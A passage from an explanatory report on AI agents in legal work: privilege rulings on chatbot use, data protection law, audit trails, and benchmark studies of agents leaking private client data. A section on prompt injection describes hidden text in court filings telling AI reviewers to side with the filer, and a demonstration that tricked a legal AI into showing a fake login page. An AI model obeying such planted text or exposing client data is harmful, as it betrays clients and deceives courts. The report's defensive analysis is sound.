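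The reply often fails for junior lawyers. An associate may have to use the firm's chosen agent, earns the same salary however much time it saves, and risks their job by refusing. Model Rule 5.2 protects juniors who follow a supervisor's reasonable answer to an arguable question of professional duty. It gives little protection to a junior who files unchecked citations, because the duty to check them isn't arguable. Juniors who secretly use AI, as the clerk in *Lifetime Well* did, are in a weaker position because they chose the tool themselves, though the supervisor still chose whether to read the cases.

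A fairer division would hold juniors responsible for the checks they had the time, information and authority to make, and for being honest about what they did. The firm would answer for the rest. Hussain's treatment in *Ayinde* comes close to this, but she was a paralegal, not a qualified lawyer, and did not draft the false citations. Forey's inexperience helped her avoid contempt proceedings, but she was still referred.

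### What an audit trail proves

Records made at the time protected Hussain. She had sent the council an email that dismissed the false citations as "cosmetic errors", and the first judge, who saw only the email, could not have known that she hadn't written it. Internal emails and notes of phone calls later showed that Forey had drafted it. Amadigwe had approved it with one instruction, to change "me" and "I" to "we". The court could see these privileged records only because the client had agreed to waive privilege.

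Missing records make it harder to assign blame and to find other affected clients. Forey had deleted her list of cases on a senior colleague's advice, so the court couldn't trace the false ones. Rasheed told the Upper Tribunal that somebody at his firm had completed the claim form and signed it in his name, but he couldn't say who. He offered a spreadsheet of who had worked on each case, but it had no entry for this one. He also didn't know how many other cases his brother had worked on.

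A good audit trail for an agent would include the instructions, searches, documents opened, drafts and approvals, each with a time and a named person. It can show that the agent never searched for contrary authority, or that the agent changed the motion after the partner approved it. It can also show that a lawyer opened each cited opinion before signing.

The log cannot show that the lawyer understood the opinion, or that the agent's stated reasons were its real ones. A complete list of searches doesn't show what a better search would have found. An approval under a shared password proves only that someone with the password clicked. The vendor may hold the log and delete it after a few months, possibly before the client discovers the error.

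A detailed log can also help the client's case against the firm. If it shows that the partner spent four seconds on a forty-page opinion, the firm will struggle to argue that the partner read it. Tests with planted errors, which the Mondaq article calls "reliance drills", would be better evidence of careful review than the log alone, if the firm also keeps the results of the tests its reviewers failed.

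## Confidentiality, privilege and data protection law

An agent's instructions, the files it opens and the log of its work all contain client information. The duty of confidentiality limits whom the lawyer may share that information with. Attorney-client privilege and work-product protection, which covers material prepared for litigation, limit what an opponent or prosecutor can obtain. Data protection law limits what organisations may do with information about identifiable people, even if it was never secret.

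### One medical file, three protections

Suppose a woman hurt in a car accident gives her lawyer her medical file, and the lawyer wants an AI tool to summarise it.

If a client suing a driver has told her law firm not to use AI and her lawyer uploads the file anyway, the lawyer breaches the duty of confidentiality. American lawyers have implied authority to share information when a case requires it, but a client's instructions can remove that authority. Despite the breach, privilege can still protect the lawyer's analysis from disclosure to the driver if the AI vendor works under a strict contract. The firm may also have complied with data protection law, which often allows the use of personal data without consent.

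A client who pastes the file and her lawyer's advice into a free chatbot to get a second opinion may lose the privilege in that advice. This can happen even though the lawyer has shared nothing and European data protection law doesn't restrict what the client does with her own data for personal purposes.

If an English firm runs the AI on its own computers and keeps a client's file for years after the claim ends to improve its templates, confidentiality and privilege are intact because no outsider sees the file. But the firm has probably broken data protection law, which forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary.

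Privilege protects the client's discussions with her lawyer about the medical file, and work-product protection covers the lawyer's analysis of it. Privilege doesn't protect the file itself in any of these situations, because the file existed before the dispute and people who claim compensation for an injury usually have to disclose their records of it.

### When the client must consent

The American Bar Association's Opinion 512 requires a lawyer to get the client's informed consent before entering information about the case into a "self-learning" tool, meaning one whose answers to others may later reveal what users entered. Consent can be required even if only one firm uses the tool, because an answer might show part of the file to a colleague who isn't allowed to see it. For other tools, the lawyer has to find out who can see the information, how long the vendor keeps it and what the vendor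 may do with it.

A lawyer does not need a client's consent to ask an AI tool a general question about whiplash claims. Sharing the client's medical file with her name removed is riskier, because the date of the accident and an unusual injury may be enough to identify her.

Under Opinion 512, a general clause in the engagement letter is not enough where informed consent is necessary. The lawyer has to explain why the tool would help, what information it would receive, and how others might use that information against the client. This criticism of boilerplate is sound, because clients can't weigh a risk that nobody has described to them, and when they sign the letter, the lawyer may not yet know which tool the firm will use.

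A client who receives a detailed form for every tool may stop reading the forms. A workable compromise is to send a short notice that names the tool and the kinds of information involved, and to ask again if the vendor's terms change or the lawyer wants to add something as sensitive as a psychiatric record.

A client's consent settles what the lawyer may do, but an opponent can still argue that the client gave up privilege by agreeing to share the information.

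### *United States v. Heppner*

Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, learned in 2025 that he was the target of a federal fraud investigation. Without any suggestion from his lawyers, he used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to write reports on his possible defences. FBI agents searched his home that November and seized about 31 documents that recorded his exchanges with Claude. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan ruled that prosecutors could read the documents. He knew of no earlier case on the question.

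Attorney-client privilege protects a communication only if it is between a client and a lawyer, is made in confidence, and is meant to get or give legal advice. Rakoff held that the documents failed at least two of these requirements and perhaps all three.

Claude isn't a lawyer, and Rakoff considered this enough to defeat the claim. He added that every recognised privilege depends on "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who owes the client duties and can be disciplined.

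He also found that the exchanges weren't confidential. Anthropic told users in its February 2025 privacy policy that it collected what they typed and what Claude answered, and used both for training. The company could also disclose data to third parties, including regulators, even without a subpoena.

Rakoff called the purpose of the exchanges a closer question. Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude in order to talk to them. But because Heppner had acted on his own initiative, Rakoff asked instead whether he wanted legal advice from Claude, and noted that Claude says it doesn't give any. When prosecutors asked, Claude said it wasn't a lawyer and recommended consulting one. The disclaimer is weak evidence of what Heppner wanted, since people often ask chatbots for legal advice anyway.

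Heppner could not make the documents privileged by later giving them to his lawyers. His lawyers also argued in passing that the documents contained information they had given him. Rakoff answered in a footnote that Heppner had waived any privilege in that information by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. The footnote may be the most important part of the ruling for ordinary clients, because it would apply to anyone who pastes a lawyer's email into a consumer chatbot.

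The work-product claim failed because Heppner's lawyers had neither prepared the documents nor asked for them. The lawyers conceded that the documents had affected their strategy but did not reflect it when Heppner wrote them. In 2021, another judge of the same court had protected material that a litigant prepared without a lawyer's direction. Rakoff disagreed with that decision, reasoning that the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking.

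A jury convicted Heppner of four charges in May 2026. Kelly (2026) writes in *GWG's Heppner hires Puff Daddy's attorneys as criminal sentencing looms* that the court postponed his sentencing in October without setting a new date, and that he reportedly plans to appeal. Defendants normally cannot appeal until they are sentenced, so an appeals court may not consider the privilege ruling for a long time, if ever.

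### *Warner v. Gilbarco* and the rulings since

Rakoff first announced his decision in court on February 10, 2026. On the same day, in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc* (2026), Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused to make Sohyon Warner hand over material about her use of AI. Warner was representing herself in an employment case in a Michigan federal court, and the defendants had asked for everything concerning her use of AI tools in the lawsuit.

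Patti rejected most of their motion because it came after the deadline, but he also gave other reasons. The federal rule for civil cases protects documents that a party prepares for litigation, whether or not a lawyer is involved. A party loses this protection only by disclosing the material to an adversary or in a way likely to put it in an adversary's hands, and he wrote that programs such as ChatGPT "are tools, not persons".

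The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Warner had no lawyer, so her case depended on work-product protection. The civil rule that protected her did not apply to Heppner's prosecution. A criminal rule does protect some documents that defendants make themselves, but only from pretrial disclosure requests, and the FBI had seized Heppner's papers under a search warrant. The waiver rules for work product and attorney-client privilege also differ, since telling almost any outsider can end the privilege. But the judges do disagree about typing into a chatbot, which Rakoff treated as telling a third party and Patti treated as using software.

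Patti's order also shows the limits of Warner's protection. Her AI-assisted analysis stayed private, but he required her to sign releases for her medical records from two therapists and a doctor.

Courts have ruled in at least five more cases, which are described in Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026), by Jones Walker, and in Costello and Tierney's *Lessons from Shealy v. Seaside* (2026).

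| Case (2026) | Who used AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Morgan v. V2X*, Colorado, March 30 | Plaintiff without a lawyer | Work-product protection can apply, but the plaintiff must name the tool |
| *Tate v. Legacy*, Texas, June 3 | Executive of a company in the case | Chats protected, but he must identify the discovery documents he gave the tool |
| *Assini v. Hayward*, New York, June 4 | A litigant | Opponent can't have the ChatGPT account |
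| *Shealy v. Seaside*, Massachusetts, June 16 | Plaintiff's romantic partner | Documents not protected |
| *Fontainebleau v. Boteach*, Florida, October 21 | Defendant | No blanket protection, so the defendant must justify each claim |

The judge in *Tate* expressly disagreed with *Heppner* and, according to Ogletree Deakins, said the Texas rules set a different standard for work product. The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* notes that the judge in *Assini* distinguished *Heppner* as a criminal case. *Morgan* is weaker support for protecting chats than it may seem. Reed Smith's *Think Before You Prompt* points out that the plaintiff's prompts and the AI's answers were not directly at issue.

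The judge in *Shealy* thought the case was closer to *Heppner*. New England Biz Law Update (2026) explains that the plaintiff's sophisticated lawyers had nothing to do with his decision to ask his partner to use ChatGPT. The result is debatable, because work-product rules commonly cover documents prepared *for* a party as well as *by* one, and he had asked his partner to prepare these documents.

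In *Fontainebleau*, a Miami Beach hotel is suing the rabbi Shmuley Boteach for defamation. The magistrate judge required evidence that Boteach had created the material in anticipation of litigation, but not that a lawyer had directed him to. Law360's *Fontainebleau Wins Access To Some Of Rabbi's AI Chats* reports that the hotel may obtain some of the chats because they could show whether he intended to harm it. A party can therefore keep a chat about defending a lawsuit private and still have to hand over one about the events that led to it.

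Most of these judges have protected AI material prepared for a civil case, but they all sit in trial courts, so judges elsewhere are free to disagree.

### What a lawyer's direction changes

Rakoff wrote that if Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use Claude, it "might arguably be said" to have worked like a professional who assists a lawyer. American courts extend privilege to some of these professionals under *United States v. Kovel*, a 1961 decision about an accountant at a law firm. The privilege covered a client's explanation of complicated finances to the accountant if it was meant to help the lawyer understand them and give advice, but not if the client wanted the accountant's own advice.

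Under that rule, a lawyer could ask the injured client to use a particular secure tool to turn her medical file into a timeline for the lawyer. A standard line in engagement letters telling clients to "use AI to prepare" would be much less convincing, because it wouldn't connect any particular exchange with the lawyer's advice. A lawyer's direction also doesn't make a consumer service confidential. Rakoff didn't say how he would have ruled if Heppner had followed his lawyers' instructions but used the same version of Claude under the same terms.

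According to the National Law Review, *Heppner* depended on the consumer terms and the lack of direction from counsel, and changing either fact would change the analysis. This overestimates the effect of better terms, because Rakoff considered it decisive that Claude isn't a lawyer, which better terms would not have changed. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) is right, though, that people overstate the decision when they conclude that using AI automatically waives privilege.

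*Heppner* is also about a client acting alone. When a lawyer uses an agent to prepare for trial, the instructions and results come from the lawyer's own work, which is what Rakoff thought the work-product doctrine should protect. A lawyer can still lose that protection by passing the work to an expert witness. In a ruling reported in December 2026, a federal judge held that the prompts an expert's team had used to select documents for her were part of the basis for her opinions. According to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), the other side was therefore entitled to the prompts, but nobody had kept a complete record of them.

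For privilege, a lawyer's involvement at the start matters more than their approval at the end. Under Rakoff's reasoning, the reports Heppner had already made would not have been privileged even if his lawyers had then reviewed every word and adopted the best ideas.

### The comparison with email and cloud documents

Critics of *Heppner* object that courts don't treat other online software this way. A client can write to her lawyer through Gmail or draft her questions in a cloud document without losing privilege, although Google stores the text and may have to give it to the authorities. Rakoff answered that using a cloud word processor isn't "intrinsically privileged" either. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer the critics, who argue that storing a document with an outside company doesn't destroy a privilege that would otherwise exist.

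The objection is strong against his reasoning on confidentiality. Paul, Weiss, an American law firm, observes in a memo on the ruling that privacy policies fairly commonly allow disclosure to regulators and other third parties. If such a clause ended confidentiality, very little online communication with lawyers would remain privileged. Training on users' text is a better reason to treat a chatbot differently, because the company then uses the text for its own purposes as well as storing it.

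Courts sometimes look at the terms of an email service. When employees write to their personal lawyers from a work account, American judges may ask whether the employer banned personal use or reserved the right to read messages. These cases are precedent for examining a vendor's policy as one factor among several.

Rakoff's point that Claude isn't a lawyer holds up better against the comparison with email, because a chatbot responds to the client's message, whereas an email provider only carries it to a lawyer. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the ruling on the ground that generative AI takes part in the conversation. Quinn Emanuel's *A Tool-Based Framework* (2026) argues for treating AI as a tool. The firm was defending Heppner at the time, so it had a professional interest in the argument.

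Both descriptions fit some uses. A client who asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in a letter to her lawyer is using it much like a word processor, but if she asks whether to accept a settlement, she is seeking advice from something that isn't a lawyer. Heppner's reports on defence strategy are closer to the second case. The result in *Heppner* is therefore easier to defend than the statement that sharing information with an AI company is like sharing it with any other third party.

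### Open and closed tools in England

In the immigration decision that criticised Zubair Rasheed's supervision, the Upper Tribunal also said that uploading confidential documents to an "open-source" tool such as ChatGPT places them "on the internet in the public domain". In its view, a lawyer who does this breaches confidentiality, waives privilege and may be referred to the solicitors' regulator. Legal Futures' *Solicitor faces probe after putting client documents into ChatGPT* reports that a solicitor had admitted doing this. Judge Fiona Lindsley said that closed tools such as Microsoft Copilot could summarise documents without these risks.

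The warning about consumer tools is sensible, but the explanation is inaccurate. ChatGPT isn't open-source software, whose code anyone may inspect and reuse. Slaughter and May's *Privilege and AI hallucinations* takes "open" to mean that the vendor keeps what users enter and trains its models on it. Even then, a private chat isn't on the public internet, where an opponent could search for it. English law also allows a client to show a privileged document to one outsider in confidence and still withhold it from everyone else.

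DAC Beachcroft notes that these remarks did not determine the outcome of the case, so a later court could depart from them, but a lawyer would be unwise to count on that. It would also be unwise for a firm to rely on a product's name, because the same company may sell consumer and business versions with different terms.

### European data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the United Kingdom's closely related version divide responsibility between controllers and processors. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. A law firm that has an AI vendor summarise a client's medical file is normally the controller, and the vendor is its processor. They need a contract that limits the vendor to the firm's instructions, requires security and covers any other companies the vendor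 uses. If the vendor trains its own models on the file, it becomes a controller for that use and has to justify it separately.

Under the GDPR, the firm needs a legal basis for using the file, such as a legitimate interest in handling the claim. Health data also requires a specific exception, and one covers data necessary to bring or defend a legal claim. A firm can therefore often proceed without the client's consent. The exception is unlikely to cover a vendor's use of the data to improve its product. The firm must also limit the data to what the task needs, so if the claim is about a broken wrist, it should leave out the client's psychiatric history.

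Sending the file to the United States counts as a transfer abroad, and giving the vendor's American staff access to a server in Europe may also count as one. The firm can rely on the EU–US Data Privacy Framework if the vendor has joined it, or on standard contract clauses with an assessment of the risks. The EU's General Court upheld the framework in September 2025, but the EU's highest court had struck down both its predecessors.

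When personal data reaches someone who should not have it, the controller must normally notify the data protection regulator within 72 hours, unless harm to the people concerned is unlikely. In its advice on uploads to ChatGPT, the Upper Tribunal therefore recommended involving the Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator.

Professional rules apply in addition to the GDPR. In its October 2025 guide to generative AI, the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe warns lawyers against entering client data without adequate safeguards. German law is more specific, and lets a lawyer give an outside provider access to client secrets only as far as the service requires and under a contract that binds the provider to secrecy. If the service directly serves one client's case, that client must also consent. A German firm could therefore comply with the GDPR and still need an injured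 client's consent to hire a vendor to analyse their file.

The United States has no general federal data protection law. Its health privacy law, HIPAA, applies mainly to healthcare providers, insurers and companies that handle records for them. A firm that defends a hospital may have to follow it, but one that represents an injured patient usually doesn't. The patient relies more on her lawyer's duty of confidentiality, her firm's contract with the AI vendor and any state privacy law.

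### Training, retention and preservation orders

If a vendor trains a model on the medical file, the text slightly changes the numbers that determine the model's answers, and deleting the stored copy doesn't reverse those changes. The model will probably never repeat the file, but researchers have extracted passages of training text from language models.

A vendor that promises not to train on client data may still store it. Vendors often keep prompts and answers, commonly for 30 days, to investigate misuse, and some of their staff may be able to read them. Some business customers can negotiate zero retention, under which the vendor discards the text after producing the answer. Law firms often buy their agents from one company that runs them on another company's model, so they need to check both companies' terms.

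A court can override a deletion schedule. In May 2025, in copyright litigation by the New York Times and other publishers against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had deleted themselves. The order also covered many businesses that used OpenAI's models through their own software, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero-retention agreements. OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended that September. A lawyer who deleted a chat about the medical file in June 2025 could not assume that OpenAI had deleted it too.

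The publishers then sought a sample of the logs, and the court allowed them to obtain 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. National Law Review's *Your AI Conversations Are Not Privileged* (2026) connects this ruling with *Heppner*, which came from the same court. Rakoff relied on a January 2026 decision from the publishers' litigation for the view that users lack substantial privacy interests in conversations they voluntarily gave OpenAI. A forced disclosure by OpenAI probably wouldn't waive a client's privilege, but a client can't easily claim privilege over a conversation without knowing it is in the sample.

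Client files often contain an opponent's confidential documents, which a court's protective order may restrict. According to Kirkland & Ellis (2026), the order in *Warner* barred uploading documents marked confidential to "any AI platform", which seems to include a secure tool on a law firm's own servers. The court in *Morgan* set a narrower rule, according to Baker Botts. It allows a party to use an AI platform if the provider has agreed by contract not to train on the documents or disclose them to third parties, and if the user can have all confidential data deleted on request. A provider under a preservation order like the one imposed on OpenAI could not have met the deletion condition, so zero retention is safer than a right to deletion.

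In *Tate*, the Texas judge protected the executive's chats but required him to list the produced documents he had given to ChatGPT. Minerva26's *Your Protective Order Wasn't Written for ChatGPT* (2026) notes that the ruling leaves open whether he breached the protective order. A party can therefore keep its chats private and still be penalized for the documents it uploaded.

People who expect litigation must preserve relevant evidence, so firms can't have everything deleted. The National Law Review advises that instructions to preserve documents must now address AI use. A firm also needs an audit trail to show how it supervised an agent. It can meet both needs and protect client confidentiality by keeping the log on its own systems, with the same access limits as the client's file, and requiring the vendor to retain nothing.

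## How agents expose client data and what human approval can stop

Suppose the injured woman's lawyer has chosen a vendor with good contract terms and asks an agent to draft a demand letter to the driver's insurer. The letter should describe her injuries and costs and propose a settlement. Her file also contains psychiatric notes unrelated to the accident, and an email telling her lawyer the lowest sum she would accept. The lawyer will approve the letter before the agent sends it.

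### The path of the data

The agent starts by opening documents, and the permissions someone at the firm gave it, perhaps long before this case, determine how many it can open. Vendors advertise wide access as an advantage. In a company announcement in Utah Business, *Filevine Unveils New Groundbreaking AI Legal Assistant* (2025), Filevine promises lawyers that they can chat with "100% of their matter data", including client emails, medical records and negotiation histories.

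Everything the agent reads becomes part of its context, the text the model works from. Unless the firm runs the model itself, the software sends this context to the model provider at each step. If the agent takes eight steps and opens the psychiatric notes at the second, the provider may receive them six times before the letter is finished.

To find out what similar injuries are worth, the agent might also search the web for the client's age, occupation and diagnosis, which reveals them to the search company. It may pass the file to a second agent, or save a summary in its memory for later tasks. Meanwhile, the software logs the instructions, documents and drafts. The lawyer reads the letter after all of this has happened.

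| Where the data goes | Who could see it | Human decision that can prevent the exposure | When the lawyer approves the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's context | Colleagues who can view the agent's work | Which documents the agent may open | After the exposure |
| The model provider | The provider, and anyone who obtains copies it keeps | Which provider and terms to accept | After |
| Search engines and other tools | The company that runs each tool | Which tools the agent may use, and what it may send them | After |
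| Memory | Anyone whose later tasks draw on it | Whether each matter has its own memory | Usually after |
| Logs | IT staff, auditors and sometimes the vendor | What the software records and who may read it | Usually after |
| The finished letter | The insurer | Approval of the letter | Before |

The claim that a final human arbiter ensures "data privacy control" is therefore true, at most, for the last row. That row matters a great deal because the insurer could use the client's lowest figure against her, while the model provider has little interest in it. In the other rows, any protection comes from earlier decisions. The lawyer who gives final approval may have made those too, but in a large firm an IT department or a managing partner usually makes them, and an associate who approves the letter may not even know which folders the agent can open.

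### What the finished document does not show

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how often a check of the final output misses exposed private data. Each of its 1,000 tasks, a quarter of them legal, came with a set of private facts and a list of the ones the task required. Five models did each task twice, once as a single agent and once as a pair in which one agent delegated work to the other. In 34.9% of the legal runs with two agents, the final output was clean but the agents' messages or shared memory contained private facts that the task didn't need. Across all fields, the figure for two agents was 41.7%.

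Using two agents reduced leaks in the final outputs from 43.2% of runs to 27.2%, but 68.9% of runs exposed something once the researchers also counted messages and memory. A lawyer who saw only the outputs would have concluded that privacy had improved. In a smaller test, a filter on the final output cut its leak rate from 48% to 1% but left the rate inside the system at 31%. A lawyer who removed every secret from every letter would also miss the leaks inside the system.

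Many of these exposures would not be breaches of confidentiality. El Yagoubi and colleagues count a leak whenever one agent gives another a fact it doesn't need, even if no person or outside company ever sees it. Rates varied widely among the models they tested, which date from 2024. Internal messages leaked in 28.1% of runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96.2% with Mistral Large. In a separate test of four software frameworks without attacks, the rates were only 28% to 35%. The researchers attribute the higher rates in the main experiment to its attacks, but the rate there was about as high without attacks (69.3%) as with the strongest ones (66.3%), so the size of the problem is uncertain.

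Agents also read more than they need. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han et al., 2026) tested ten models on 1,182 tasks from 16 fields, including legal services. Each task could be completed without taking in unnecessary personal data, and nobody was trying to trick the agents. They still took in data outside the task's scope in 7% to 52% of cases. Models that completed more tasks generally took in more of this data, but GPT-5.1 completed nearly as many as the best model and did so in only 21% of cases, so an agent can perform well without reading everything. Instructions to respect privacy prevented only a small part of the unnecessary reading. All these models are more than a year old.

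### How well approval protects what goes out

The lawyer's approval comes before the insurer sees the letter, so it can prevent that disclosure if the lawyer notices the leak. *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (2024) tested whether people notice leaks when an agent drafts messages for them. Participants often preferred the agent's draft, or thought both drafts were good, even when the agent's revealed more than their own. Harmful disclosures rose from 15.7% to 55.0%. The tasks were personal, such as answering email, and lawyers may do better because they are trained in confidentiality. But a private detail can look like an improvement because it makes a letter more specific.

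Reviewers may have many leaks to catch. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on simulated office tasks in which the agent found both facts the recipient needed and facts the recipient shouldn't see. The models revealed at least one sensitive fact in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. Models that passed on more of the necessary facts also tended to leak more. DeepSeek-R1, which leaked least, passed on only 53% of the necessary facts. One failure the paper mentions is revealing a walk-away price during a negotiation, and the injured client's email contains such a price.

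Newer models still leak. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) reports leak rates for 12 agents on 936 tasks, from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The researchers kept only tasks that had made another agent leak, so these rates are probably much higher than in ordinary work. The differences between agents are more informative than the rates themselves. Claude Opus 5's leak rate rose to 43.6% when it ran in different agent software, so a firm can't judge an agent by its model alone.

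When Guo and colleagues ran each task five times, the share of tasks on which Claude Opus 5 leaked at least once rose to 46.0%. One run without a leak is therefore weak evidence that an agent will protect client data. On average, the agents revealed 17.1% of the protected credit-card details but 84.7% of personal preferences. A lawyer reviewing the demand letter should check not only for account numbers but also for facts that look ordinary, such as the client's wish to settle before Christmas.

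Better training may reduce leaks. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes small models trained to protect the interests of the person they represent. In one closely examined model, most replies revealed nothing the other side could exploit, often because the agent asked a question instead of explaining its position. The remaining leaks happened when the agent over-explained a legitimate point, which is a reason to keep demand letters short.

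Software can also check messages before they go out. *AgentPrivArena* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested a second model that listed the information an agent had read and then examined each outgoing message. This checker could let a fact through, make it less specific or block it. Across five agents and 389 tasks, the leak rate fell from 46.8% to 17.8% with almost no loss of helpfulness. A general instruction to be careful reduced it only to 43.0%.

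The check worked best when it tested whether sharing a fact with a particular recipient was appropriate for the purpose. When it tested only whether the fact identified someone, the leak rate was 26.5%. A human reviewer could apply the first test too. The check still let through leaks in more than one task in six, and it never withheld a document the agent asked to read.

### Standing access and other clients' secrets

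A lawyer who pastes documents into a chatbot decides each time what to share, but an agent with standing access to email and document stores can open whatever a task seems to require without anyone deciding separately about each document.

Restrictions on that access can also fail. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* describes a bug, first identified in January 2026, that let Copilot Chat read users' Sent and Drafts folders and summarise emails labelled confidential, despite rules that should have kept it out. Microsoft has since released a fix. The bug affected organisations that had set the right restrictions, and a person approving the summaries could not have prevented this because Copilot had already read the emails. The bug exposed emails to the model and not to the public, so it doesn't refute the Upper Tribunal's view that closed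 tools such as Copilot are safer than open ones.

Information can also cross from one client's matter to another's. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) describes a legal agent that cites a confidential settlement while working on a different case. The agent may also paraphrase the information, so a search for the other client's name would not find it. A firm's library of standard clauses carries a similar risk because, as *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) points out, it works as a long-lived memory used for every later draft.

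Suppose the agent has stored the fact that the same insurer confidentially paid another client $90,000 for a broken wrist, and it puts that figure in the demand letter. The lawyer may take it for good research. A lawyer can stop the letter only by recognising where the figure came from, and one who never worked on the other case has no reason to suspect that it is confidential.

Sometimes even a careful review comes too late to prevent a breach. A firm may bar some lawyers from seeing information about a matter because of a conflict of interest. If an agent puts that information in a draft for one of those lawyers, the breach happens when the lawyer reads it, even if the lawyer then deletes it.

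### Hostile instructions in documents

An outsider can hide instructions for an AI in a document the AI will read, a technique called prompt injection. Bush and Gray explain in *Prompt Injection Hacking* that a language model processes its user's instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, with no enforced boundary between them. The model may therefore follow a sentence in a contract as if the lawyer had typed it. The risk is especially high in litigation because the opposing party writes many of the documents a lawyer's agent has to read.

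*The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One* (Lee and Wood, 2026) compares three incidents. In July 2026, a man representing himself in Connecticut hid text in a motion that told any AI reviewing it to agree with him. The court didn't use AI on filings. Judge Walter Spader saw the text on a printout and sanctioned the man for the attempt. In Brazil, two lawyers tried something similar on a labour court, but its software flagged the passage before the model processed it. The court fined them about $16,000.

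The remaining incident, which matters most for client data, was a demonstration by researchers at the security company PromptArmor. In December 2025, they showed that a doctored document could make vLex's Vincent AI display a fake login page that would send a lawyer's password to an attacker. They also showed that an attacker could extract data without the lawyer clicking on anything. vLex fixed the flaw after learning of it.

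A lawyer who reads the original document may notice that an agent's summary is slanted. But if a hidden instruction makes the agent send out a client's file during its research, the file is exposed before the lawyer has a draft to approve. Judge Spader made the related point that Connecticut's rule on verifying AI output doesn't cover a person who manipulates the input.

Lee and Wood advise firms to screen incoming documents and to rank AI tools by what they can do rather than what they can read. Screening will miss some instructions in the documents, so limiting the agent's powers is safer. An agent that reads an opponent's documents doesn't need an email tool or access to other clients' files.

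### Security failures at vendors and law firms

Client data can also be exposed without any mistake by an agent. *How I Reverse Engineered a Billion-Dollar Legal AI Tool* (2025) describes how a security researcher found in October 2025 that an outsider could reach a law firm's entire file store through a Filevine website. A search for the word "confidential" returned nearly 100,000 results. The researcher stopped there and told Filevine, which confirmed in November that it had fixed the problem. The flaw affected one firm and a system that was not in production, and the account reports no theft. Filevine's "release click" for outgoing email would not have protected these files.

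Stored conversations create the same danger. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026), the AI service 302.ai left 17.6 million files exposed, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information. Nobody has confirmed that a malicious outsider opened the files. 302.ai is a general service, but a legal vendor that keeps its customers' prompts accumulates similar records.

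*Four Canadian Law Firms Hacked* (Bressler, 2026) quotes a Globe and Mail report on hackers who stole client files from four of Canada's top firms, apparently after phoning lawyers and posing as IT staff. So moving data from a vendor to a firm's own computers doesn't necessarily make it safer.

### California's rules on access and transmission

In its 2026 guidance, the State Bar of California says lawyers must evaluate and limit an agent's standing access to email, client files and other internal systems, and must put monitoring and access controls in place. It warns that a poorly configured agent may disclose information across matters or expose privileged material. Lawyers also can't rely on a vendor's general marketing assurances, and may need to consult a security expert.

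Lawyers must not let an agent transmit client information on its own "without appropriate safeguards and human review". This rule covers automated communications, filings and data transfers. It requires safeguards as well as review, so a lawyer who approves each letter but gives the agent unlimited access would not meet it.

The guidance leaves unclear what counts as a transmission. Taken literally, "data transfers" would include every time the software sends the agent's context to an outside model provider, and no lawyer could review each one. A more workable reading would have the lawyer approve the provider and its terms in advance and review letters and filings individually. Web searches are hard to assign to either group because only some of them contain client information.

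### Which controls work

Limiting which documents the agent can open is the most dependable control because it doesn't rely on the model's judgment. For the demand letter, the firm could give the agent access to only the accident-related medical records and bills, and only until the draft is finished. But the agent then can't find anything the lawyer forgot to include, such as an old note about an earlier injury to the same wrist. The lawyer also has to know the file well enough to choose the documents, which takes some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

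Separate memories and search indexes for each matter would keep the $90,000 settlement out of the letter, but they would also stop the agent from reusing good work from earlier cases. A firm can still reuse some of that work if a person removes client information from a clause before adding it to a shared library. This review protects every later draft that uses the clause, and the reviewer knows which client the clause came from.

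Zero retention reduces what a hacker or a court could later obtain from the provider, but the provider still receives the same data. Zero retention also has no effect on the firm's own memory and logs.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that a working system for privileged documents needs a model that runs on the firm's own premises or one from which no data leaves. Client data then doesn't pass through an outside provider. Information from one matter could still reach another, and a web search tool, if the firm allowed one, would send queries out. A sole practitioner might also protect a server less well than a large vendor would.

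A lawyer still needs to approve anything the agent sends out, because the other controls can fail. Approval should cover searches containing client details as well as letters. To limit the number of approval requests, software could block only those searches and refer them to the lawyer.

### When oversight creates more copies and readers

A full audit trail helps a firm prove what its agent did, but it can also collect a client's most sensitive information in one place. The system by Sinha and colleagues logs every step so that an attorney can trace a privilege decision to the exact passage behind it. In a privileged email, that passage may be the client's admission that her case is weak. Filevine's announcement lists audit logs among the data its assistant can use, so the assistant could draw on the record of one task while working on another.

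Some methods of catching errors also send client data more often or to more companies. Classifying each document ten times to measure the agent's uncertainty means sending the document to the model at least ten times. If a second company's model checks the draft, that company receives the client's information too.

Human review can expose client data to more people. Lawyers on the same case can usually read its documents anyway, but a quality-control team that samples work from the whole firm will see files it would not otherwise open. The firm can have members of each case team review the samples instead, though they may be less willing to criticise a colleague's work. Removing names before an outside reviewer reads a sample protects clients better, but can hide errors such as a letter addressed to the wrong person.

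A useful log can record which version of a document the agent opened, when, and who approved the result, without copying the text out of the client's file. Sinha and colleagues attach a hash to each logged step. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and it changes if someone alters the data. A firm could use hashes to show later which version of a document the agent read without keeping another copy.

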